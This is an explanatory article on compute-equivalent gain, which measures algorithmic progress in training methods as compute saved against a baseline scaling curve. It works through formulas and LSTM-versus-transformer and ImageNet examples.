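# Compute-equivalent gain: stating an algorithmic improvement as training compute saved against a baseline scaling curve

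## Training compute, scaling curves and the compute-equivalent gain

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) states an improvement in training methods as a saving in computation. If an older method needs 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train a language model to a certain level of performance, and a newer method needs only 10²², the newer method has a CEG of 3 over the older one. Researchers use the measure to compare techniques that have little else in common, and to separate progress due to better methods from progress due to larger training runs. The measure depends on the empirical finding that, for a given method, performance improves with computation along a fairly predictable curve. Researchers can use that curve to estimate how much more computation the older method would have needed to match the newer one.

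### Training compute and loss

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text before it. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

The training compute C of a transformer, the usual architecture of a language model, is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived the 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by counting operations. To make a prediction, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or 2N operations per token. The backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter, takes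 about twice as many, or 4N, bringing the total to 6N per token.

The count leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as the part that grows with the length of the text the model is processing. Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) put the figure at 5.76 × 10²³ in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The count is about 13% lower, which matters little when measuring gains of a factor of 2 or 10.

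The standard measure of performance in this research is loss, the model's average error in predicting text it did not see in training (held-out text). A lower loss is better. The error on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about one in seven.

### Scaling curves

When researchers train models of several sizes with the same method and plot loss against compute, the best results at each level of compute fall close to a smooth curve. This is the method's scaling curve, and its usual form is

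L = E + A × C^(−α)

- L is the loss and C is the training compute.
- E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes. What remains after subtracting it, L − E, is the reducible loss.
- A is a coefficient that sets the height of the curve. For two methods with the same E and α, the one with the smaller A has the lower loss at every level of compute.
- α is the scaling exponent, the power at which reducible loss falls as compute grows.

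Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve without E, though they noted that performance must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. Later researchers added the constant because it improved the fit, according to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024). Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have because a writer can choose among several reasonable next words. E therefore depends on the text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 1.69 for their data, while Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used 1.9 for a different collection of web pages.

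Scaling curves fall slowly. In Gundlach and colleagues' fit for small modern transformers (E = 1.9, A = 86.2, α = 0.093), the loss is about 4.7 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 4.2 at 10¹⁷. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by only 19%, and halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times the compute. Because the curve is so flat, small improvements in loss correspond to large compute-equivalent gains. A new method that lowers reducible loss by 10% at equal compute is equivalent to tripling the compute.

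### Recipes, compute-optimal training and overtraining

Each scaling curve describes one recipe, which is everything that determines a trained model except the amount of compute: the architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters), the data, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and the rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. Gundlach and colleagues define "training algorithm" the same way. The older recipe in a comparison is the baseline recipe.

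The rule for dividing compute belongs on that list because a budget fixes only the product of N and D. A developer can spend it on a large model that sees few tokens or a small one that sees many. Compute-optimal training means choosing the split that gives the lowest loss. To find it, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the losses to a formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens:

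L = E + A₁/N^a + A₂/D^b

At a fixed budget, increasing N shrinks the parameter term but reduces D, which raises the token term. The best split is where a small shift in either direction raises one term by as much as it lowers the other. Using the best split at each budget recovers the one-variable scaling curve, with α = ab/(a + b). Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, give an α of about 0.154.

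"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Gopher had used about one. To test this, Chinchilla was trained on Gopher's compute budget with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter has held up reasonably well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%. They repeated the fit under three interpretations of the counts and got about 20 each time. The ratio isn't universal, though, as *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found an optimum of 10 to 12 on other collections of text.

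Most developers now deliberately train models on far more tokens than a compute-optimal run would use. A smaller model costs less to run, so training it on more tokens can save money overall. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) calls this the over-training regime. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) examined a collection of 257 models and found that the median dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) with 1 to 10 billion parameters was trained on 1,040 tokens per parameter.

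The extra training compute that overtraining requires can be estimated roughly by assuming an optimum of 20 tokens per parameter and setting both exponents to 0.31, halfway between Hoffmann and colleagues' values. A ratio of 1,040 tokens per parameter is 52 times the optimum, so at equal compute the model has √52, or about 7.2, times fewer parameters than the optimal one and 7.2 times more tokens. The parameter term grows by a factor of 1.84 and the token term shrinks by a factor of 0.54. With equal exponents the two terms are equal at the optimum, so reducible loss ends up about 19% higher. A compute-optimal run could have reached that loss with about a third of the compute. An overtrained model compared with a compute-optimal baseline should therefore have a compute handicap of roughly 3x before any differences in architecture or data are counted.

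### Two curves on one plot

In an example plot of loss against the logarithm of training compute, two curves fall from left to right, one for the baseline recipe and one for a newer recipe. The newer recipe's curve lies below and to the left of the baseline's.

A horizontal line drawn to the right from any point on the newer curve meets the baseline curve at the compute the baseline would need for the same loss. Because the compute axis is logarithmic, the length of that line represents a ratio of compute. On a base-10 axis, one unit means ten times as much. A vertical line drawn upward from the same point meets the baseline curve at the loss the baseline reaches with equal compute, and its length is a difference in performance. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, draws the same picture with capability on the vertical axis, so better methods shift the curve left and up.

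In the simplest case, the newer recipe needs the same fraction of the baseline's compute at every loss. If that fraction is one third, the newer recipe reaches with compute C the loss that the baseline reaches with 3C, so its curve is L = E + A × (3C)^(−α). This curve has the same E and α as the baseline, but its coefficient is A′ = A × 3^(−α). With E = 1.9, α = 0.1 and A = 100, chosen for easy arithmetic, the losses are as follows.

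| Training compute (FLOP) | Baseline loss | Newer recipe's loss | Difference in loss | Baseline compute needed to match the newer recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.900 | 2.796 | 0.104 | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| 10²² | 2.531 | 2.465 | 0.066 | 3 × 10²² |
| 10²⁴ | 2.298 | 2.257 | 0.041 | 3 × 10²⁴ |

The difference in loss shrinks by more than half down the table, but the compute ratio stays at 3, so a single compute ratio describes the whole gap between the curves. Once both curves have been fitted, this ratio is (A/A′)^(1/α). Such curves are called parallel because they are parallel straight lines on a plot of log reducible loss against log compute.

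Real training recipes sometimes have nearly equal scaling exponents. Gundlach and colleagues compared their modern transformer with a "retro" version that used older choices for four components: the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The fitted exponents were 0.093 and 0.089, and the four modern components together gave a gain of only 1.33.

### The CEG function and the CEG multiplier

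The compute-equivalent gain is the compute the baseline recipe needs to reach a given performance, divided by the compute the newer recipe needs to reach the same performance. A gain above 1 means the newer recipe is more efficient. The gain can vary with scale, and the formal definition by Gundlach and colleagues allows for this.

Let R be the baseline recipe and R′ the newer one. The CEG function from R to R′ is the function f such that training with R′ on compute C/f(C) gives the same performance as training with R on compute C, for every C at which such a match exists. The CEG multiplier is the value of f at one chosen C. For example, if f(10²⁴) = 4, the newer recipe needs 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP to match a baseline model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

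Here C is the baseline's compute. Someone who starts from a model trained with the newer recipe knows that model's compute, C/f(C), and has to solve for C. Choosing C also sets a performance level, because the baseline curve gives one loss for each amount of compute.

If the curves are parallel, f is constant, so a measurement at one scale gives the multiplier for every scale. Otherwise the multiplier means little without the scale at which it applies. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers: an architecture that uses only some of its parameters on each token might have a gain of 1.1 in runs of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 in runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the baseline levels off before it reaches the newer recipe's performance, no finite amount of compute would let it match that performance, so the gain there is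 undefined.

### Where the measure came from

The idea predates the term "compute-equivalent gain". In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) proposed measuring progress by the fall in the compute needed to reach past capabilities, and reported a 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019 for one level of image recognition. They borrowed the approach from classic computer science, where people judge a sorting method by the work it takes to sort a list correctly. Machine-learning researchers mostly reported new record scores instead, which are hard to add up or compare. Hernandez and Brown pointed out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is a much bigger achievement than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. They also suggested extrapolating the scaling curves of older methods to estimate how much compute those methods would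 have needed to reach a level they never attained.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "compute-equivalent gain" in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They used it to measure post-training enhancements, which are techniques applied after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. These techniques improve results on different tests with different units, so they wanted a "common currency" for comparing them. To calculate the gain, they take a model trained compute-optimally on compute C, measure its performance with the enhancement, estimate the compute C′ that an unenhanced model would need to match it, and divide C′ by C. They cite a similar measure, the "intrinsic performance" of Hilton and colleagues (2023), which is the minimum training compute needed to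 produce a model with a given performance. Davidson and colleagues also warned that the gain is relative to a family of models, because the relation between compute and capability differs between families.

Later work extended the term from post-training to training itself. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* applied it to architecture changes in a scaled-down GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, to test whether the important changes help more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues, in a 2025 paper revised in 2026, replaced the single number with the function f because they had found curves that were far from parallel. A list of multipliers measured at increasing scales can then look like a series of new inventions when it reflects one old invention whose benefit grows with compute.

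### Why a ratio of compute

Measuring the gain in compute gives it the same meaning whether the original test reported accuracy, loss or points in a game. The gain can also be converted to money. At a fixed cost per operation, a gain of 3 cuts the cost of a training run from $30 million to $10 million.

Converting compute savings to money needs some care, because the dollar cost of a run depends on more than the training method. Hernandez and Brown found that the operations needed to match ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, fell tenfold in about four years. Entrants in DawnBench, a public contest, cut the dollar cost of reaching the same accuracy 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, in less than a year. The fall in dollar cost also reflects newer chips, cheaper cloud computing and better use of the hardware, so operations are a better measure of improvements in methods.

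A compute-equivalent gain is a ratio, so it can also be multiplied by growth in compute. If developers have ten times as much compute and their algorithms use it three times as efficiently, they can train as if they had thirty times the compute and the old algorithms. Researchers call this product effective compute. Hernandez and Brown estimated its growth for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018. Compute had grown 300,000-fold through better hardware, more spending and more chips working in parallel, and they multiplied this by a 25-fold efficiency gain over the same years to get 7.5 million. They described this estimate as more speculative than the rest of their paper. The efficiency gain came from matching the performance of a 2012 image classifier and the compute growth from the largest runs of 2018, so the multiplication assumes that a gain measured at a small scale holds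 at a much larger one, as it would if the scaling curves were parallel.

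## Comparing two recipes at equal performance and at equal compute

Hernandez and Brown found a 25-fold efficiency gain by reproducing a 2012 model's accuracy with newer methods. The effective compute they wanted to estimate involves the opposite comparison. They define it by imagining that someone had scaled up the training of 2012 models until they reached the capabilities of 2018, adding compute, parameters, data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Both comparisons match the performance of the old and new recipes, and researchers call either result a compute-equivalent gain, though the two results can differ by a factor of ten. Researchers can also give both recipes the same compute and compare the resulting models' performance.

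### Formulas for the three comparisons

Suppose the baseline recipe follows the curve L = E + A × C^(−α) and the newer recipe follows L = E + A′ × C^(−α′), with the same irreducible loss E.

To find the gain at the old level, start from a baseline run with compute C, which has a reducible loss of A × C^(−α). The newer recipe reaches the same loss with some other amount of compute, C₁, so A′ × C₁^(−α′) = A × C^(−α). Solving for C₁ and dividing C by it gives

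G_old(C) = C/C₁ = (A/A′)^(1/α′) × C^(1 − α/α′)

This is the CEG function f.

To find the gain at the new level, start from a run of the newer recipe with compute C. The baseline needs C₂ to match it, where A × C₂^(−α) = A′ × C^(−α′). Solving for C₂ and dividing it by C gives

G_new(C) = C₂/C = (A/A′)^(1/α) × C^(α′/α − 1)

In an equal-compute comparison, both recipes get the same budget C, and the result is a difference in loss:

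ΔL(C) = A × C^(−α) − A′ × C^(−α′)

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* compares the xLSTM, a modern recurrent architecture, with transformers trained with the same compute. It finds that the xLSTM consistently reaches a lower loss across models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters.

On a plot of loss against log compute, G_new is the horizontal distance from the newer curve to the baseline's, and ΔL is the vertical distance. G_old is the horizontal distance measured left from the baseline's curve to the newer one.

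A pair of equally good models has only one gain. If a new model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a baseline model trained with 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the gain is 5, whichever model the researcher started from. But a gain "at 10²⁰ FLOP" is ambiguous, because 10²⁰ FLOP can be the compute of the new model, as in this pair, or of a baseline model that the new recipe matches with less. If the new model's compute is C and the matching baseline's is C₂, then G_new(C) = G_old(C₂), so the two gains at C are the values of G_old at C₂ and at C.

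### Converting a difference in performance into compute

A difference in loss becomes a ratio of compute once a scaling curve supplies the exchange rate. Suppose both recipes have a budget of C and the newer one ends up lower by ΔL. The baseline's reducible loss at C is A × C^(−α), so to match the newer recipe it has to fall to A × C^(−α) − ΔL. The baseline reaches that level with compute C₂ = [A / (A × C^(−α) − ΔL)]^(1/α). Dividing by C gives

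C₂/C = [1 − ΔL / (A × C^(−α))]^(−1/α)

By definition, subtracting ΔL from the baseline's reducible loss, A × C^(−α), gives the newer recipe's reducible loss at the same compute, A′ × C^(−α′). So C₂ is the compute the baseline needs to match the newer run, and the ratio C₂/C is G_new(C). Converting an equal-compute comparison through the baseline's curve therefore gives the gain at the loss the newer recipe reaches with compute C.

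Davidson and colleagues take this approach to post-training enhancements, comparing enhanced and unenhanced models with the same training compute. Often they don't have enough published results to draw the curve, so they calculate a lower bound instead. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took about 20 times as much training compute, so they put the gain above 20.

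The conversion could also use the newer recipe's curve. G_old(C) then measures how much less compute the newer recipe could have used and still matched the baseline's result at C. If a report gives only a difference in loss, readers can't tell which of the two gains it implies.

### When the two gains agree

If the two recipes have the same E and the same exponent (α′ = α), G_old and G_new are equal at every level of compute. The power of C is then zero in both formulas, so each reduces to (A/A′)^(1/α).

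The gain is the same at the old and new performance levels whenever one recipe's curve is a horizontal shift of the other's on a logarithmic compute axis, even if the curves aren't power laws. Suppose that, for every C, a run of the newer recipe with compute C reaches the same loss as a baseline run with g × C, where g is a constant. The gain at the new run's loss is then g. A baseline run with compute C reaches the same loss as a new run with C/g, so the gain at that loss is also g. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls improvements of this kind scale-independent. Epoch AI calls the usual picture of such a shift oversimplified, because it assumes parallel lines.

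*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) relies on the same assumption. The paper fits a loss formula to about 231 language models. In the main version of the formula, better methods multiply the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data by factors that grow steadily with publication date, while the scaling exponents stay fixed. Two recipes from different years then differ by a compute factor that is the same at every level where a researcher might measure it.

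Ho and colleagues also tried three versions with other assumptions about the exponents, including exponents that change over time. The main version predicted held-out models slightly better, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.91, while the alternatives typically scored between 0.88 and 0.91. This is fairly weak evidence that the exponents stayed the same.

If two recipes share an exponent but differ in irreducible loss E, the gain still depends on the compute budget and on the loss at which it is measured. Suppose both recipes have loss E + A/C^α at compute C, with A = 100 and α = 0.1, but E is 1.90 for the baseline and 1.85 for the newer recipe. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the gain is 1.63 measured at the baseline's loss and 1.67 measured at the newer recipe's loss. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the two gains are 3.3 and 3.8. Beyond about 10³³ FLOP, the newer recipe's loss is below 1.90, which the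 baseline can't match with any amount of compute.

Two architectures tested on the same text should have the same E, since E is meant to describe the text. Gundlach and colleagues checked this by fitting E separately for three architectures, allowing values between 1.3 and 2.2. All three fits were close to 1.9, the value they then used throughout.

### When the exponents differ

With a shared E and different exponents, both gains depend on how far apart the curves are at equal compute. Let r be the baseline's reducible loss divided by the newer recipe's reducible loss when both have compute C:

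r(C) = (A/A′) × C^(α′ − α)

Substituting r into the earlier formulas gives

G_old(C) = r^(1/α′) and G_new(C) = r^(1/α)

The two gains are the same ratio raised to different powers, each the reciprocal of a scaling exponent. The gain at the old level uses the newer recipe's exponent, because the researcher finds the match on the newer recipe's curve. The gain at the new level uses the baseline's exponent. Scaling exponents are small, so both powers are large. An exponent of 0.067 gives a power of about 15, and 0.093 gives about 11.

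If the newer recipe has the steeper curve (α′ > α), both gains grow with compute. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies G_old by 10^(1 − α/α′) and G_new by the larger factor 10^(α′/α − 1). The gains are related by ln G_new = (α′/α) × ln G_old, so G_new is larger wherever the newer recipe is ahead. If α′ is 1.4 times α, an old-level gain of 10 corresponds to a new-level gain of about 25, and an old-level gain of 1,000 to about 16,000. The two gains are equal only at the compute where the curves cross, where both are 1.

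If the newer recipe has the shallower curve, both gains shrink as compute grows and become losses past the point where the curves cross. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) gives an example from an architecture that runs a central group of layers repeatedly. Enlarging only that group, while keeping the number of layers before and after it fixed, caused the compute multiplier to fall below 1 at the largest budgets.

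### The LSTM and transformer experiment

Gundlach and colleagues are among the few to have directly measured two language-model recipes whose exponents differ. Their baseline is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard architecture for language before the transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a compressed summary of the earlier tokens, whereas a transformer can access every earlier token directly.

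The transformers had about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 million to 20.5 million. Within each architecture, the researchers varied the network's width and kept its proportions constant. The LSTMs had a single layer. The researchers also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size.

Both architectures were trained on the same sample of C4, a collection of web pages, with the same 50,257-token vocabulary and sequences of 128 tokens. Each model saw 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual compute-optimal ratio, to avoid stopping too early. The scaling curve uses only the best loss at each level of compute, so continuing a run past its best point does no harm, but stopping before that point would leave a gap in the curve.

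The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, can determine the result of a comparison like this one. A good value for one architecture or size may be poor for another, so Gundlach and colleagues tuned it separately for each architecture. They tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths in short runs, estimated the best rate at each width, and fitted a trend to set the rate for the full runs. They also removed dropout, which older LSTM recipes used to prevent overfitting. This helped the baseline, since the change lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9 in a test on one small LSTM.

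By the 6 × N × D rule, the largest LSTM run would have used about 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest transformer run about 2 × 10¹⁷. Epoch AI, describing an earlier version of the experiment, put the LSTM runs under 10¹⁷. For each architecture, Gundlach and colleagues took the best results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward, subtracted 1.9, and fitted a power law to the remaining loss:

- LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

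The transformer has a lower fitted loss in the range of the experiment despite its larger coefficient, because its exponent is steeper. The coefficient is the reducible loss that the formula would give at 1 FLOP, far less compute than any real run uses. The fitted curves cross at about 10¹³ FLOP.

The transformer fit is very tight (R² = 0.999), and its exponent agrees with earlier work on similar data. The LSTM fit is looser (R² = 0.980), and its exponent is harder to check against earlier work because Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how LSTMs scale. They acknowledge that a more thorough search for good LSTM settings at every size could narrow the gap or even change the LSTM's exponent. An earlier study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol also found that transformers improved faster than LSTMs as compute grew.

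### Working through the numbers

At 10¹⁷ FLOP, the LSTM's fitted reducible loss is 39.7 × (10¹⁷)^(−0.067) = 2.88. The transformer's is 86.2 × (10¹⁷)^(−0.093) = 2.26. The ratio r is 1.274, so the LSTM's reducible loss is about 27% higher.

Raising 1.274 to the power 1/0.093 gives a gain of about 14 at the old performance level, so a transformer would need 7.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP. At the new level, the exponent is 1/0.067 and the gain is about 37, so an LSTM would need 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP.

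The same calculation at four levels of compute gives the following results.

| Compute C (FLOP) | LSTM loss | Transformer loss | Difference at equal compute | Gain at the old level | Gain at the new level | LSTM compute needed for the new level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 5.26 | 4.70 | 0.56 | 7 | 15 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10¹⁷ | 4.78 | 4.16 | 0.62 | 14 | 37 | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10¹⁹ | 4.02 | 3.37 | 0.64 | 49 | 220 | 2.2 × 10²¹ |
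| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.21 | 2.66 | 0.55 | 365 | 3,600 | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |

The last row uses the compute that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023. At that compute, the two versions of the gain differ by almost exactly a factor of ten. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain at the old level by 1.9 and the gain at the new level by 2.4.

As with parallel curves, the difference in loss shrinks at large scale. Here it peaks at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while both compute ratios keep growing. Someone who looked only at the loss difference might conclude that the transformer's advantage was fading.

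These figures come from rounded constants, and the large powers magnify the rounding error. An LSTM exponent of 0.0665 also rounds to 0.067, but using it with the same coefficient raises the 3,600 to about 5,600. At the two loss thresholds where Gundlach and colleagues report gains, the rounded constants give gains about 15% lower than theirs. The bottom row is useful for comparing the two definitions, but it does not precisely measure the transformer's advantage.

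The gain at the new level also depends on extrapolating to LSTM runs larger than any in the experiment. At 10¹⁷ FLOP, the matching LSTM run would be about 37 times larger than the largest one trained. Even at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where the fitted range begins, the LSTM needs 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, slightly more than the largest LSTM run used. The gain at the old level is better supported at 10¹⁷ FLOP, because LSTM runs reached about that size and the matching transformer takes little compute to train. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, both versions of the gain are extrapolated.

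Small gains are easier to measure at equal performance because the baseline needs little extra compute to match them. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* compares several transformer variants at matched loss by interpolating only between completed runs. Near 10²⁰ FLOP, one variant is about 1.34 times as compute-efficient as a standard transformer. The standard transformer therefore needs only about 34% more compute to match it, whereas an LSTM baseline would need dozens or thousands of times as much.

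The choice of version affects published figures too. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a gain of 1,309 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP to the move from LSTMs to an early-style transformer with a compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens. Their fit for that transformer, 74.9 × C^(−0.089), gives about 230 at the old level and 1,400 at the new level. The published number is evidently a gain at the new level, although the paper's formal definition takes C to be the baseline's compute. (Their headline total of 3,360 looks like the 3,600 in the table, but it is a different quantity. It includes an estimated factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token.)

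The two gains can also differ when developers keep the architecture and change only how they divide compute between parameters and tokens. Under Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule, parameters grew with compute as C^0.73 and tokens only as C^0.27. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula was correct and calculated how much compute the old rule wasted. By that formula, the waste was almost zero at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP an optimal split would have reached the same loss with 3.7 times less compute. This is the gain at the old rule's level of performance. The formula also implies that a developer using the old rule would have needed 9.2 × 10²² FLOP to match an optimally divided run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a gain of 7.1. Ho and colleagues calculated a saving of 2 to 4 times for this change at the scale of the largest models of their time.

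### Which question each comparison answers

A developer can use the gain at the old level to estimate what it now costs to reproduce an existing capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the fall in this cost the access effect, because it lets more people train models of a given quality. The fall includes savings from cheaper hardware as well as better methods. In one of the paper's examples, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Someone who wants to know how soon a small company could train a model equal to one of today's best needs this version of the gain.

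An equal-compute comparison shows how much a new method improves performance for a developer with a fixed amount of compute. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. It benefits anyone who trains a model, but the developers with the most compute reach new levels of performance first. The effect weakens when performance has a ceiling. Classifiers of handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better method can hardly improve their accuracy, however much compute it saves.

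The gain at the new level measures how much more a developer would have had to spend without the new method, assuming they insisted on the same result. Suppose a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP costs $1 million, an invented price. A transformer can match an LSTM trained on that budget for about $2,700. A developer who spends the full $1 million on a transformer instead gets a loss of 2.66 rather than 3.21, which means a typical probability of about one in 14 for the correct token, up from one in 25. Matching that result with an LSTM would cost $3.6 billion. Nobody would have paid that for this improvement. A developer without transformers would have accepted a worse model or looked for another method, so $3.6 billion is a poor estimate of what the transformer was worth to them.

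For similar reasons, Hernandez and Brown thought their 44-fold gain in image recognition might strongly underestimate progress. It covered only the years after AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, had reached the target accuracy, so it left out any compute AlexNet had saved compared with scaling up earlier systems. They guessed that scaling up DQN, a 2013 game-playing program, until it matched AlphaGo at the game of Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. But they warned that comparisons like this can produce astronomical numbers without much meaning, and recommended looking at the whole scaling curve in such cases.

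Their data also include VGG-11, an image classifier from 2014 that needed more compute than AlexNet to reach any accuracy AlexNet could reach. Its gain at those accuracies was therefore below 1, but its final accuracy was higher than AlexNet's. A comparison based only on the compute needed to match AlexNet would have counted VGG-11 as a step backward.

The distinction matters for forecasts. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separates catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to reach an existing capability, from progress at the frontier. Researchers can measure catch-up progress from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute, but measuring frontier progress requires estimating how an old recipe would perform at a scale nobody tried. According to the post, the two can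 diverge even if the scaling curves are parallel, because developers can use a capable model's output as training data for smaller models. This reduces the compute needed to reproduce an old capability but doesn't help the first developer to reach a new one.

Forecasts also have to allow for gains that grow with compute. Forethought notes that a method with a gain of 3 today might have a gain of 100 if it were discovered later, when training runs were larger. Davidson argues that how much such methods should change forecasts of AI progress depends on exactly how companies measure their gains.

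## Estimating the gain from training runs and historical data

Researchers can estimate a compute-equivalent gain by training a model with each recipe until it reaches a target, fitting a scaling curve to many runs of each recipe, or running a regression on other people's published models. Two of these methods have given gains that differ by a factor of two, even within a single set of experiments.

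### Training to a threshold

The simplest procedure fixes a level of performance, usually the final result of an older model. The researcher trains a newer model, records the compute used when it first reaches that level, and divides the older model's compute by this amount. This requires only one run of each recipe and gives the gain at that level.

Hernandez and Brown got their 44-fold gain in image recognition this way. Their target was 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because their copy of AlexNet had that accuracy at the end of training. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. They compared AlexNet with 15 later architectures, mostly using open-source versions and their suggested settings. For each one, they calculated the training compute by multiplying the operations per image by the 1.28 million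 images in an epoch (one pass through the training data) and by the number of epochs the model took to match AlexNet.

| Architecture | Year | Epochs to match AlexNet | Operations per image (billions) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
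| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

For EfficientNet the calculation is (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39) = 44. A factor of about 22 comes from needing fewer epochs and a factor of 2 from using less compute per epoch. The table lists only architectures that set a record for efficiency, and many of the others had much smaller gains. ResNet-50 had a gain of 2.2, although its final accuracy was far higher than AlexNet's.

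The result depends on details of the runs that have little to do with the quality of the architectures. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 epochs and took another 28 to improve by the last 0.3 points. If its designers had stopped training at 62, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a gain of 30.

The learning-rate schedule mattered even more. At first, many of the newer models matched AlexNet at exactly epoch 31, when the schedule cut the learning rate tenfold and accuracy jumped. Hernandez and Brown then smoothed the schedule for every model except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 without meaningfully changing final accuracy. They still regard the 44-fold estimate as conservative, because AlexNet's settings suited this accuracy level and the newer models' settings suited a higher one. Model size matters for the same reason. When they shrank a ResNet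 to better suit the target accuracy, its efficiency improved 2.1-fold.

Researchers can apply the procedure to runs they didn't carry out if they know when the newer model passed the target. Hernandez and Brown compared the transformer with Seq2Seq, a recurrent translation model from 2014 that took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The transformer's whole run took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, but its developers told Hernandez and Brown that it had matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through, so the gain was 61. Dividing the total compute of the two runs gives 12, and this ratio is only a lower bound when the newer model finishes ahead.

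The estimated gain also depends on the target accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet (counting only the model's first guess) halved every 7.7 months for a target of 60% and every 0.67 months for a target of 88%.

### Testing one component at a time

The same procedure can measure the gain from a single change to a training recipe. In an experiment called an ablation, researchers train a model with and without the change and keep everything else the same.

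Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimated the gain using two small copies of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each variant for 50,000 steps and used the unmodified model's final loss as the target. They treated every step as using the same amount of compute for a given model size, so the gain is 50,000 divided by the number of steps the variant needed to reach the target.

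| Change to the model | Gain, about 50 million parameters | Gain, about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three changes above together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

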